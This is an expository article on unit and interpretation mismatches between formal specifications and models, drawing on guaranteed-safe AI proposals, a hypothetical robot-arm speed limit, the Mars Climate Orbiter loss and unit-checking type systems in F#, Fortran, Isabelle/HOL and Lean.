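# Units, types and interpretation mismatches between a specification and its model

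## How a specification and a model can be consistent and still disagree

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves acceptably. The proof needs a specification, which formally states what behaviour is acceptable, and a model, which describes the system and its surroundings mathematically. The two share variables. For example, a speed rule in the specification constrains a speed variable, and the model's equations determine how that variable changes.

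An interpretation mismatch occurs when the specification and the model use the same symbol for different things in the world, or for the same thing on different scales. For example, the specification may give a force in newtons while the model gives it in pounds, or the specification may measure time in seconds while the model measures it in simulation steps. Each document can be free of contradictions and correct as its own author reads it. A proof that combines them can still be worthless as a statement about the physical system, even though nothing in the proof will look wrong.

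### Guaranteed-safe AI

These mismatches matter wherever people rely on proofs, and one family of proposals in AI safety would rely on them heavily. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI systems, because testers can miss serious failures and because conditions in use drift away from conditions in the test. They proposed AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Their Definition 3.1 builds the guarantee from three components:

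- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its environment. It should cover every future effect that bears on safety, and err on the side of caution where that is feasible.
- A specification states which effects are acceptable. It encodes society's criteria for risk, which collective deliberation should ideally settle.
- A verifier produces the guarantee itself, for instance a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure, that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

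An appendix to the paper states this formally. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions from past observations. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permissible set. States are elements of a set S, and the definition doesn't indicate what any number in a state measures. That is normal in mathematics, but it means someone has to make sure separately that the number in the specification and the number in the model measure the same thing on the same scale.

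The paper also grades each component on its own scale, with levels 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers. No level on any of the scales covers agreement between the components about units. The closest is level 4 for specifications, where neural networks supply learned links between human concepts and physical states.

The largest practical test of these ideas has since changed course. Dalrymple became a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder. In April 2025 his Safeguarded AI programme had £59 million in funding and nine teams working on quantitative guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That November, he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency had stopped selecting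 a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general frontier models were acquiring the needed skills faster than he had expected. Ammann, the new programme director, published the current thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves £18 million into software tools for modelling and proof and puts cybersecurity first among the applications. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027.

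Nobody has such a guarantee for a frontier model. Current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave, according to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reports Dalrymple's warning that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time. The change of plan has, if anything, made interpretation more important. Ammann expects AI systems to take over most of the proof search, after which "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans have to audit. The unit of a variable is one of those assumptions.

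### Three kinds of fault

A formal symbol has no meaning until somebody interprets it. A proof checker processes v ≤ 250 as a variable, a relation and a numeral. Logicians interpret such a formula by assigning a mathematical object to each symbol, so that v ranges over the real numbers and ≤ is their usual order. This is enough for a proof, but it doesn't connect the real number 1.3 to an arm that moves at 1.3 metres per second. Engineers make that connection outside the formalism, in a comment, a design document or their heads.

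A quantity is a measurable property, such as the speed of a gripper or the mass of its load. A unit is the reference amount used to express a quantity as a number, so the same speed is 1.3 in metres per second and 1,300 in millimetres per second. A quantity's dimension expresses it as a product of powers of base quantities, such as length, mass and time. Every speed has the dimension length divided by time, whatever its unit. A type is a label on an expression in a program or specification that a checker uses to determine which operations make sense. If the label records a dimension or a unit, the checker can use simple algebra to reject a sum of metres and seconds.

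Three different faults can each result in a valid proof and an unsafe machine. The specification can be wrong, for example if its author believed the safe limit was 400 mm/s when it is 250 mm/s. The model can be wrong, for example if it leaves out the time the brakes take to engage, so the real arm overshoots the point where the modelled arm stops. Or both can be right, but the people who wrote them interpreted a shared symbol differently. Only this last fault is an interpretation mismatch. It is hard to find by review because the specification's limit and the model's physics are each correct when read alone.

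Validation and verification, two standard checks in systems engineering, can both miss the mismatch. Song and colleagues describe validation as asking "did I build the right system?" and verification as asking "did I build the system right?". A team that validates only the written specification will approve it, and the verifier will confirm that the model matches it. Validating the finished system, for example by timing the arm with a stopwatch, would expose the fault, and the definition of validation does cover the final system. This is easy for a robot arm, but it may not be an option for a power grid, or for an AI system whose worst behaviour nobody wants to provoke even once, which is much of the reason for wanting a proof.

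### A robot arm with a speed limit

In a hypothetical example, a factory wants a robot arm to move no faster than 250 millimetres per second whenever a person is near. The engineer who builds the world model works in metres, so v in the model is the arm's speed in metres per second. It lies between 0 and 2 because the motors cannot exceed 2 m/s. A safety engineer takes the limit from a data sheet in millimetres per second and writes the specification as "whenever a person is near, v ≤ 250".

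The verifier searches for a reachable state in which a person is near and v exceeds 250. The model has no state with v above 2, so the search finds nothing and the proof succeeds. It would succeed for any controller, even one with no sensor for people. In the notation of Dalrymple and colleagues, ψ(π, m) = 1 for every policy π, so the result carries no information about the policy the factory installs. Engineers call such a proof vacuous, because it succeeds only because the condition can never fail in the model. The verifier has established that the arm stays below 250 m/s (900 km/h), but the intended limit was 0.25 m/s. The real arm may swing past a person at 2 m/s, eight times the intended limit, even though its certificate is correct.

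The usual allowance for model error does not help here. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the paper gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that a policy proven safe over n steps will satisfy the specification in reality. In the example, the model can predict the arm perfectly, so ε is zero and the formula gives a probability of 1 that the policy will satisfy a rule nobody wanted.

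With the units swapped, the model stores v in millimetres per second, between 0 and 2,000, and the safety engineer, thinking in metres per second, writes v ≤ 0.25. The rule now sets a limit of a quarter of a millimetre per second, at which the arm would need more than an hour to travel one metre, so any useful movement near a person violates it. The verifier returns a counterexample, perhaps a harmless motion at 100 mm/s. Somebody sees that this is well under the intended limit of 250 mm/s and quickly finds the mistake.

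If a rule's intended limit is L in unit a but the model uses unit b, the proof applies to a limit of L in unit b, which is b/a times the intended one. A larger unit in the model loosens a maximum and tightens a minimum, and a smaller unit does the reverse.

| Intended rule | As written | Unit in the model | Limit in the proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 250 mm/s | v ≤ 250 | m/s | 250 m/s | False proof |
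| Speed at most 0.25 m/s | v ≤ 0.25 | mm/s | 0.25 mm/s | False alarm |
| Distance at least 0.5 m | d ≥ 0.5 | mm | 0.5 mm | False proof |
| Distance at least 500 mm | d ≥ 500 | m | 500 m | False alarm |

A mismatch that loosens a limit does not make a proof fail. A team that debugs its specification by running the verifier investigates failed proofs and tends to leave successful ones alone. It therefore repairs the mismatches that tighten a limit, and most of the mismatches left in the finished product will be the dangerous ones that loosen a limit.

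A unit error of a factor of 1,000 is relatively easy to catch, because it makes the rule either so lax that a simple vacuity check would expose it or so strict that nothing can move. A factor of two or four is harder to notice because every number remains plausible. The most famous unit error in engineering was a factor of 4.45. A proof against a limit four times too high can still take real work and rule out some bad controllers, so it looks like any other good proof.

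### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter on 11 December 1998 to observe the Martian weather and relay signals for a lander, and lost it on 23 September 1999 as it arrived at Mars. The case involved no formal proof, but it has the structure described above because a sound navigation model took in numbers from another team's software and processed them on the wrong scale. The main source is NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999).

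The spacecraft held its orientation with reaction wheels, flywheels whose spin absorbs unwanted rotation. The pressure of sunlight gradually added momentum to the wheels, and small thrusters fired occasionally so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. A program on the ground called SM_FORCES ("small forces") calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used to work out the trajectory. The project's Software Interface Specification set the file's format and units and required impulse in newton-seconds, but the program wrote it in pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software, which read the values as newton-seconds, underestimated each impulse by a factor of 4.45.

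Each such error was tiny, but there were many because the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. They were familiar with an earlier mission, Mars Global Surveyor, which had symmetrical solar panels. The new orbiter had a single panel on one side, which caught the sunlight unevenly. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft by 180 degrees every day to cancel the effect, but they later dropped the plan as unnecessary and did not tell the navigators. The orbiter ended up about 169 km lower than planned. If the error grew in proportion to the number of firings, which is a crude assumption, the expected number would have put the orbiter roughly 12 to 17 km too low, and it would probably have survived even with the wrong unit in its file.

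Format errors made the files unusable for the first four months of the flight, so the navigators had to use e-mails from Lockheed Martin Astronautics, the contractor that had built the spacecraft and operated it. Within about a week of the first usable files, in April 1999, it was apparent that something was wrong with the modelling of the firings. The navigators could not see how large the error was, because they measured the spacecraft's velocity through the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which reveals motion only along the line of sight to Earth, and most of the thrust was perpendicular to that line. As the orbiter neared Mars, the team computed its path from Doppler and range data together, from range data alone, and from Doppler data alone. The Doppler-only solutions consistently put it closer to the planet than the others did, but nobody resolved the discrepancy.

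The last planned course correction, on 15 September, aimed for a first closest approach of 226 km above the surface. Over the next week the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before the engine burn to enter orbit it fell to 110 km. Engineers considered 80 km the lowest survivable altitude. The signal was lost behind Mars 49 seconds early and did not return. Six days later, investigators found the factor of 4.45, and a reconstruction with corrected values put the closest approach at 57 km.

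The board named the failure to use metric units in the ground software as the single root cause, and added eight contributing causes:

1. The undetected error in the modelling of the spacecraft's velocity changes.
2. A navigation team unfamiliar with the spacecraft. It had joined shortly before launch and missed the design reviews.
3. The decision not to carry out a fifth course correction, which the team discussed in the last hours but had never prepared.
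4. A systems engineering process that handled the transition from development to operations poorly.
5. Inadequate communication between the parts of the project. The orbiter's own computer calculated the firings correctly in metric units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of these data until long after launch.
6. Too few navigators, with three missions to run at once.
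7. Inadequate training, including training in the use of the interface specification.
8. Verification and validation that did not adequately cover the ground software.

The interface specification did state which unit to use, contrary to the popular version of this story, in which one team worked in metric units, the other worked in English ones, and nobody had specified either. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for the agency's own staff, confirms that the requirements called for metric units and that the contractor delivered software that worked in English ones. (The direction of a unit error is easy to get wrong. The same case study describes the figures in pounds as too large by a factor of 4.45, when they were too small.) The error could therefore be classed as plain non-compliance, because the program did not meet its requirement. It was still an interpretation mismatch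 for the navigation software, which could not detect that the figures were in the wrong unit.

The requirement existed, but the project lacked a check against it. The board's second report, NASA (2000), found that the project had either not completed its interface control process or completed it with too little rigour, and that the ground software did not appear to have been tested end to end against the interface specification. Nobody submitted the anomaly through the formal reporting system either. Tom Gavin of JPL, quoted in the NASA case study, declined to blame any one person. He said that people make errors, and that the problem was that he and his colleagues had not checked the whole chain and caught this one. For the sister mission, Mars Polar Lander, then about three weeks from landing, the board recommended an audit of all data passing between JPL and Lockheed Martin for compliance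 with the interface specification.

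## Dimensions and units as types

Since the late 1970s, programming-language researchers have worked on automating the kind of check that the orbiter project lacked. They usually put each number's dimension or unit into its type, so that a compiler can detect mismatches before the program runs.

### The group of dimensions

A list of exponents describes a dimension completely. If the order is mass, length, time, then speed is (0, 1, −1) and force, which is mass times acceleration, is (1, 1, −2). Multiplying two quantities adds their lists, and dividing subtracts them. For example, speed times time gives (0, 1, −1) + (0, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 0), which is a length. A pure number has the list (0, 0, 0) and is called dimensionless.

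Dimensions form an abelian group under multiplication. The order and grouping of a product make no difference, a dimensionless factor leaves a dimension unchanged, and every dimension has an inverse that cancels it. *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL* (Foster and Wolff, 2023) proves these laws in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The laws let a checker decide whether two dimensions are equal, however a programmer has written them, by comparing a few whole numbers.

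One working example is *CORSIKA 8* (2026), a framework for simulating particle cascades. Its C++ type for a dimension contains eight whole numbers. The first seven are the exponents of length, mass, time, electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity. When the program multiplies two quantities, the compiler adds their exponents. The compiler rejects code that adds two quantities whose exponents differ.

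### Typing rules

The same algebra works for units, with exponents for the metre, the second and so on. For a value with unit u and another with unit w, the rules are:

- Addition, subtraction and comparison require u = w. A sum or difference keeps the unit, and a comparison gives true or false.
- Multiplication gives the unit u·w and division gives u/w, without any condition.
- Raising a value to a constant power n gives uⁿ. The power has to be a constant because the checker works before the program runs.
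- The functions exp and log accept only dimensionless numbers and return dimensionless numbers.

The arguments of exp and log must be dimensionless. If x were a length, the series for exp(x), 1 + x + x²/2 + …, would add a number, a length and an area. Because log(kx) = log k + log x, changing the unit of x would shift log x instead of scaling it.

*Decidable By Construction* (2026) illustrates the rules with Newton's second law. The compiler accepts F − ma because mass times acceleration is in newtons, like force. If a programmer writes velocity in place of acceleration, the compiler rejects F − mv because it subtracts kg·m/s from newtons.

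### Inferring missing units

Programmers don't have to label every variable, because a checker can infer many units. For example, if the function f(x, y) = x·x + y has no labels, the checker starts with unknown exponent lists a for x and b for y. The product x·x has the list 2a, and the addition requires 2a = b. There are no other constraints, so x can have any unit u, and y and the result must both have the unit u².

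Now suppose another line of the program passes an area in square metres as y. The exponent of the metre in b is 2, so it is 1 in a, and x must be in metres. If the program passes a length in metres as y instead, the equation becomes 2a = 1, which has no solution in whole numbers, so the checker reports an error.

A whole program produces a system of such linear equations. The system has one solution, a family of solutions (for code that works with many units) or none (for code with a unit error), as *Dimensional Type Systems and Deterministic Memory Management* (2026) explains. Andrew Kennedy's *Dimension Types* (1994) shows that every expression with a valid type in his system has a most general type, and gives an algorithm that finds it. Kennedy's work underlies the unit types in Microsoft's language F#.

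### The scaling theorem

Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, proved that the behaviour of a function that passes a unit check cannot depend on how large the units are. Suppose a function f takes a number with any unit u and returns a number with unit u². Then f(kx) = k²f(x) for every positive k. For example, switching the input from kilograms to pounds multiplies the input number by about 2.2 and the output by about 2.2².

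The proof amounts to comparing two runs of the same program, one on x and one on kx. At every step, a number with unit uⁿ in the second run should be kⁿ times its counterpart in the first:

- Non-zero literals such as 2 are dimensionless, so they are the same in both runs. Zero may have any unit, which is harmless because k·0 = 0.
- Multiplication preserves the pattern, because kᵐa · kⁿb = kᵐ⁺ⁿab.
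- Addition preserves it too, because kⁿa + kⁿb = kⁿ(a + b). This step needs the typing rule. If the program could add a length to an area, the sum ka + k²b would have no common power of k to take out.
- Comparisons give the same answer in both runs, because a < b exactly when kⁿa < kⁿb for positive k. Both runs therefore take the same branches and repeat each loop the same number of times.

The pattern holds up to the final result, which has the unit u² and so differs by k².

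Kennedy notes that a typed expression with a true-or-false result gives the same answer whatever positive numbers stand for the kilogram, the metre and the second. For specifications, this is the most useful consequence. If the robot arm's rule were v ≤ 0.25 m/s, with the unit as part of the expression, it would allow the same physical motions after the whole model switched to millimetres.

The theorem also shows that the type determines the exponent but leaves the constant factor unconstrained. Setting x = 1 in f(kx) = k²f(x) gives f(k) = k²f(1) for any positive k, so f(x) = c·x² for positive x, where c = f(1). (Negative inputs may have a different constant, because the program can test the sign of x.) By the same reasoning, a function that takes any mass and any speed and returns a value with the dimensions of mass times speed squared must be c·m·v² for positive inputs, so ½mv² and mv²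 both type-check as kinetic energy.

An error in the dimensionless constant c can be dangerous in a safety proof. If a rule limits the energy of a collision and the model computes ¼mv² instead of ½mv², every type is correct, but the proof allows twice the intended energy. In *Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem*, Botta and Jansson (2023) say they would like a type system to derive by itself that a force computed from a mass and an acceleration is α·m·a "for some α", which would still leave the constant open.

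The type determines even less when two inputs have the same unit. If f takes two positive numbers with unit u and returns a number with unit u, the scaling rule gives f(x, y) = x·g(y/x), where g can be any function of a pure number. This is a small case of the Pi theorem, the central result of dimensional analysis. The sum, mean, maximum and minimum of two distances all have this form, so a controller that should react to the nearer of two people would pass the check even if its programmer had typed "max" instead of "min".

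### Checking dimensions and checking units

Pound-seconds and newton-seconds have the same dimension, (1, 1, −1), so a checker that recorded only dimensions would have passed the orbiter's file. It would have missed the factor of 4.45, as it would any other constant factor. A checker that records units treats the pound and the newton as different symbols and rejects the mixture. Language designers have three main ways to handle several units of one dimension.

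Kennedy recommends putting units rather than dimensions into types wherever a language allows several units per dimension. In F#, programmers convert between units with typed constants. Microsoft's *Units of Measure (F#)* shows a function that converts grams to kilograms by dividing by 1000 g/kg. The type checker would not catch a mistyped constant of 100 g/kg, because the units would still cancel.

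*A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) addresses part of this problem by taking conversion factors from a table of declarations and checking that the table is consistent. If the table declares a yard as 3 feet, a foot as 0.3048 metres and a yard as 0.9 metres, the checker rejects it, because 3 × 0.3048 is 0.9144. But the checker can only find a wrong factor that conflicts with another declaration, so it accepts a table that defines the pound of force once, with the wrong number.

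Conversion also weakens Kennedy's theorem, because a program that converts metres to feet depends on the size of a metre relative to a foot. Allen proves that such programs keep their invariance only if all units of one dimension grow or shrink together. He also gives a procedure for programs whose inputs and results are numbers, vectors or matrices. It can prove that no error in the declared factors would change the answer, find the ratio by which an error would scale the answer, or be inconclusive. An auditor could use the ratios to decide which conversion factors to look up by hand.

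*CORSIKA 8* records only the dimension in the type and stores each value in a common base unit, converting it on entry. Each dimension therefore has only one unit inside the program, so checking dimensions is enough. But if a programmer enters a figure in pound-seconds and declares it as newton-seconds, every later check will pass. The method also assumes that any two units of one dimension are convertible, an assumption that *A Theory of Conversion Relations for Prefixed Units of Measure* (2022) rejects as unsound.

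A type can also hold a scale factor relative to the base unit along with the exponents, so that a pound-second is (1, 1, −1) with the factor 4.45. The compiler can then work out the ratio between any two such types and insert the multiplication, a possibility that Kennedy mentioned in 1997. This is convenient, but it hides conversions from the reader of the code. Allen's language requires the programmer to request each conversion. His reason, which he credits to the computer scientist Guy Steele, is that exact matching of units helps programmers manage the rounding errors of computer arithmetic.

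All three methods need a correct label where the number originates, and the label has to reach the program that uses the number. F# checks units during compilation and then discards them. If both of the orbiter's ground programs had used unit types, but the file passed between them had contained numbers without units, each program could have passed its own check and the spacecraft would still have been lost.

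### Hard cases

In Kennedy's system, zero can have any unit, and every other literal written without a unit is dimensionless. Under this rule, the type checker would have rejected the robot arm's v ≤ 250, which compares a speed with a dimensionless number. The safety engineer would then have had to add a unit, probably mm/s.

A looser rule can make the check worthless. Danish, Orchard and Rice (2024), in *Incremental units-of-measure verification*, give the example f(x) = x + 2, where the 2 takes on whatever unit x has. An input of 1 inch gives 3 inches, or 7.62 cm, but the same length entered as 2.54 cm gives 4.54 cm. Their own checker makes one exception, for a literal assigned directly to a variable with a declared unit. This saves a lot of labelling, but it lets an engineer declare a limit in metres per second and set it to 250, copied from a data sheet in millimetres per second.

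Kennedy allows only whole-number exponents on units, arguing that a unit like kg^½ suggests a poor choice of base units. His theorem also shows that a function built from basic arithmetic that turns u² into u for every unit u can only return zero or fail to return. This is because a root-finding method needs a first guess with unit u and cannot build one from a number with unit u². Language designers therefore have to supply the square root as a built-in operation.

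Allen allows fractional exponents because they occur in physics (the amplitude of a quantum wavefunction on a line has the unit m^−½) and because a library's author cannot know in advance which roots users will need. However, a checker that allows them also accepts some mistakes. In the example x·x + y with y in metres, it accepts the code and gives x the unit m^½.

Some scientific formulas take the logarithm of a quantity that has a unit. Danish and colleagues came across such formulas and left them for future work. A programmer can usually divide by a reference value first, for example log(p / 1 Pa) for a pressure p. The units must cancel, so Allen's checker rejects the logarithm of metres divided by feet until the programmer converts the ratio to a pure number.

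**Matrices with mixed units.** Engineers often describe a system by a vector whose entries have different units, such as an arm's position in metres and its speed in metres per second. An ordinary array type cannot describe such a vector because it has one unit for all its entries. *Type Inference for Linear Algebra with Units of Measurement* (Griffioen, 2013) extends Kennedy's types to vectors and matrices with mixed units, and Allen's language also supports them. If a matrix turns inputs with units u₁, u₂, … into outputs with units w₁, w₂, …, the entry in row j and column i has the unit wⱼ/uᵢ. For example, in a matrix that moves the arm's state forward by one time step, the entry that turns speed into a change of position is in seconds, and its value is the length of the step. Allen's language can express matrix inverses of a fixed size, but not algorithms that repeat until they converge,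 such as a general eigenvalue solver.

### Adding unit checks to existing programs

Most scientific code has no unit types, and adding them can be laborious. In F#, a programmer who labels one function with units may have to label every place that calls it. Danish and colleagues suspect this burden is why scientists rarely use unit checkers, even though scientists know how to check units on paper. The team extended CamFort, an open-source analysis tool, with a unit checker for Fortran that lets people add labels gradually. The labels are comments, so compilers ignore them.

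The checker first suggests which variables to label. For the ballistics formula x = ½at² + v₀t + x₀, it suggests a, v₀ and x, and then infers that t is in seconds and x₀ in metres. To do this, it collects the program's unit equations into a matrix, tests whether they have a solution and, if they do, solves them with a whole-number version of Gaussian elimination. The standard method can leave an equation such as 6x = 4y, which would make y 1.5 times x. The team modified the algorithm to introduce a new unit α in such cases, which gives x = 2α and y = 3α.

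Solving all the equations at once becomes slow in large programs, so the checker can solve each module separately and keep only a short summary of the units each function takes and returns. In a fluid-flow program of about 500 lines, this cut the equations for the main module from about 5,000 to 471, and the analysis took 10 seconds instead of 48. In an artificial test with 15 functions, each with 20 variables and two arguments, the analysis took 8.5 seconds instead of 1,010. The gain was smaller with four arguments per function, where the analysis took 82 seconds instead of 457.

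The team also tried the checker on the Weather Research and Forecasting model, which has more than half a million lines of Fortran. They chose files whose comments mentioned units, and reported on three files with about 900 lines between them:

- In a chemistry file, they found an equation that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, an error of a factor of a trillion. By the scaling theorem, the two numbers look the same to a type checker. The unit analysis could lead the team to the equation, but a person had to notice that the exponent had the wrong sign.
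- In an ocean file, they found contradictory units in intermediate results for wind speed, which they reported to the model's developers.
- In a file on water vapour, the checker flagged an equation that mixed a temperature change in kelvins with one in degrees Celsius. The result was correct, because a change of one degree is the same size on both scales. With absolute temperatures, the same mixture would have caused an error of 273.15 degrees.

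Three files chosen for their documentation cannot show how common unit errors are in the model, but they give an idea of the work involved. The team added 71 labels to those files and the modules they depend on, and often had to consult textbooks and papers to find out which unit the original programmer meant.

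## Units in formal specification and modelling languages

Unit types in a programming language catch unit errors in the program, but a safety proof is about a specification and a model, which engineers often write in other languages. These languages may record a unit in a comment, in an attribute of a variable or in its type, and they differ in whether a tool has to check it. Some tools check units and others check only dimensions. Methods for converting between units also vary.

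### The Isabelle/HOL library

*A Sound Type System for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements* (Foster and Wolff, 2026) presents a library for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that covers the International System of Units (SI). Foster and Wolff know of no treatment in a proof assistant that is more comprehensive. An earlier version of the library was used in an industrial case study on an autonomous underwater vehicle.

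The library gives each quantity a type N[D,S], where N is the type of number, D the dimension and S the system of units. Twenty metres has the type ℝ[L,SI], a real number with the dimension of length in the SI. Thirty pounds has the type ℝ[M,BIS], a mass in the British Imperial System. Isabelle rejects the equation "20 m = 30 lb" because the two sides have different types. N can also be a 32-bit integer, a floating-point number or a vector, so a model in real numbers and its implementation in machine arithmetic can use the same dimensions.

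The difficult part is D. Some proof assistants have dependent types, which can contain a dimension's list of exponents directly. Types in Isabelle/HOL can contain other types but not values, so Foster and Wolff use a workaround:

1. They define dimensions as ordinary data, namely lists of seven exponents.
2. For each base dimension they create a type with exactly one element. The element carries no information, and the type serves only as a tag, such as L for length or T for time.
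3. Two further constructions build new tags from old ones, one for products and one for inverses. The tag for speed is L·T⁻¹.
4. A type class, which is a group of types that all support some operation, collects the tags. Its operation, QD, turns each tag into its list of exponents. If the order is length, mass, time and then the other four, QD(L·T⁻¹) is (1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0).
5. The type N[D,S] contains exactly those quantities whose stored exponents equal QD(D).

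Isabelle compares tags by their spelling, so it treats L·T⁻¹·T, the tag of a speed multiplied by a time, as different from L. The usual equals sign therefore cannot compare the product with a length. To allow the comparison, the library has a second kind of equality, which holds if the numbers and the exponent lists both agree. The conference paper about the library, *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL*, also describes a coercion, dnorm, that rewrites a tag in a standard form. With dnorm, Isabelle can prove that 5 m/s times 10 s equals 50 m.

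dnorm returns 0 when a quantity's dimension differs from the target. This keeps the logic sound, but it would be an awkward default in a safety rule, because a speed of 0 satisfies any positive maximum. The paper addresses this by checking that the dimensions agree before the coercion.

The type records the dimension and the system, but not the unit. An hour and a second have the same type, time in the SI, and the library defines an hour as 3,600 seconds. As in CORSIKA 8, the number in a quantity is always in the base unit, so 250 mm/s contains the number 0.25. If the safety engineer in the robot arm example had written the limit as 250 mm/s in this library, the proof would have used the right limit, whichever metric unit the model's author preferred.

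### Converting between systems

To convert a quantity from one system to another, the library needs seven positive factors, one for each base dimension. It raises each factor to the quantity's exponent for that dimension and multiplies the number by all the results. An international yard is 0.9144 m, so the library multiplies a volume in cubic yards by 0.9144³, or about 0.765, to get cubic metres. The library can convert between any two systems by way of the SI, so each system needs only factors to and from the SI.

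The separate tag for the system matters because some unit names have several meanings. The British gallon, in the old imperial definition, is 277.421 cubic inches, 20% larger than the American gallon of 231. Yards vary much less. The imperial yard in the library is 0.9143993 m, less than a millionth shorter than the international yard.

A tag for a whole system of units can still lead to errors, because it also fixes the unit of every derived quantity. The library's imperial system has the yard, the pound of mass and the second as base units, so a force of 1 is one pound-yard per second squared, or 0.415 N. The pound of force used in the Mars Climate Orbiter's file is 4.45 N. If a programmer had entered the orbiter's figures as imperial impulses without first defining the pound of force, every type would have been correct, but the conversion to newton-seconds would have made the impulses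 too small by a factor of 10.7, a larger error than the original one.

### Mistakes in the paper and in the library

The conference paper *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL* wrongly gives 30 lb as about 9.07 kg in the introduction of both its preprint and its accepted version. The correct figure is 13.61 kg (9.07 kg is 20 lb), which the library would compute, since its factor is 0.453592338 kg to the pound. The paper also prints the wrong exponent of time for pressure, though the library uses the correct one. Isabelle checks the library's theorems but not examples typed into a paper by hand.

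The library has mistakes of its own. In the edition of 6 February 2026, Foster and Wolff define:

- the degree as 2π/180 radians, which is twice its true size
- the acre as 4,840 cubic yards instead of square yards, which makes it a volume
- the imperial ounce as a twelfth of a pound, although another part of the library correctly has a sixteenth
- the type name "Acceleration" as length divided by time, which is a speed

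These mistakes are in the definitions rather than the logic. Isabelle verifies that theorems follow from definitions, but it cannot check whether a degree in the library is the same size as a degree elsewhere. The paper's figure of 37.8 g for an ounce was calculated correctly, but the definition it was based on is wrong.

The consequences of a unit mistake depend on whether it produces an error. A user who declares a variable as an "Acceleration" and gives it a value in m/s² will get a type error and soon find the cause. Confusing degrees with radians produces no error message, so if a rule limits a robot's joint to 45 degrees and the model works in radians, the proof will allow the joint to reach 90 degrees.

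More test theorems would have caught most of these mistakes. *Theory SI_Imperial*, the library's file of imperial units, defines a foot as a third of a yard and then proves that it is 0.3048 m, so an error in either number would make the proof fail. The section on accepted units includes similar tests for the hour and the watt-hour but not for the degree, where the test "360 degrees equals 2π radians" would have failed.

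### Z, Event-B and Newton

The Isabelle library's idea of a type with a number and a dimension comes from Z, a specification language based on set theory. Hayes and Mahony extended Z in 1995 with types of the form M ⊙ D, where M is the number type and D the dimension. According to *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL*, their work had no implementation, so a person had to do the checking. Gibson and Méry later added dimensions, measurements and unit conversions to Event-B, a language for developing a system model through successive refinements.

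*Newton* (Lim and Stanley-Marbell, 2018) describes a language, also called Newton, that hardware designers use to describe the physics around a set of sensors, so that compilers for other languages can use the information. Each signal's definition includes the name of its unit, a symbol and a derivation. Time, for example, has the name "second", the symbol s and no derivation, while speed is derived from distance divided by time. Designers can then state invariants, which are relations that the signals should obey, such as the law that links a pendulum's length to its period. A compiler can read these invariants and add code that checks them while the program runs.

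The name of a unit is text for human readers and does not guarantee that the sensor delivers numbers in that unit. An invariant can help detect a mismatch by comparing measurements. For example, a pendulum's period is proportional to the square root of its length. If the length sensor reported feet where the definition had metres, the number would be 3.28 times too large and the predicted period 1.8 times too long, so the prediction would disagree with a clock. Unit types cannot detect this fault because they compare only labels. However, the invariant works only if the sensors measure related quantities, and it would miss an error small enough to be lost in the noise.

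### Lean

Lean is a proof assistant with dependent types, so a library can put a dimension's exponents directly into a type. Several groups have written unit libraries for it recently, and no single one has become the standard:

- *lean units* uses one structure for quantities with a unit and quantities with only a dimension. Engineers can calculate with 9.81 m/s², while people who write proofs can ignore units and work with dimensions.
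- *Lean4Physics* (2025) includes PhysLib, a community library for physics with seven base units. It contains proofs that physical and ordinary mathematical quantities are interchangeable.
- In an online discussion of Walck, Tooby-Smith and Tao (2025), in *physical units*, the mathematician Terence Tao announced that he had written a version of the SI, and of abstract units in general, "for fun".

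Each library defines its own quantity type. If the specification and the model use different libraries, somebody has to write a translation between the two types, and neither library's checks would catch a unit error in that translation.

Allen also used Lean, to prove the theorems about his calculus of units and conversions. His type checker returns each type with a proof that it is right, so it cannot accept an expression with inconsistent units. Users have to label everything, because he has not extended Kennedy's method of inferring units to a language with conversions. His checker for tables of conversion factors rejects inconsistent tables, and also consistent ones that leave a conversion factor undetermined, such as a table that declares the foot and the metre as lengths but gives no relation between them. Because it calculates with exact fractions, it would also reject a table that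 defined one "foot" both as the international foot and as the old American survey foot, which differ only in the seventh decimal place.

Allen calls his Lean code, rather than his paper, "the source of truth". This rule is sensible for cases like the 9.07 kg, where the code was right and the text was wrong, but it would not have helped with the degree.

| Language or tool | Where the unit goes | Is the check compulsory? | What the check covers | Conversion |
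|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortran with CamFort | Comment | No, someone has to run the checker | Units | Programmer writes the factor |
| Newton | Attribute of a signal | No, it depends on the compiler that reads the description | Dimensions and physical invariants | One unit per signal |
| Isabelle/HOL library of Foster and Wolff | Definition of the value; the type has the dimension and system | Yes | Dimension and system | Automatic within a system, by request between systems |
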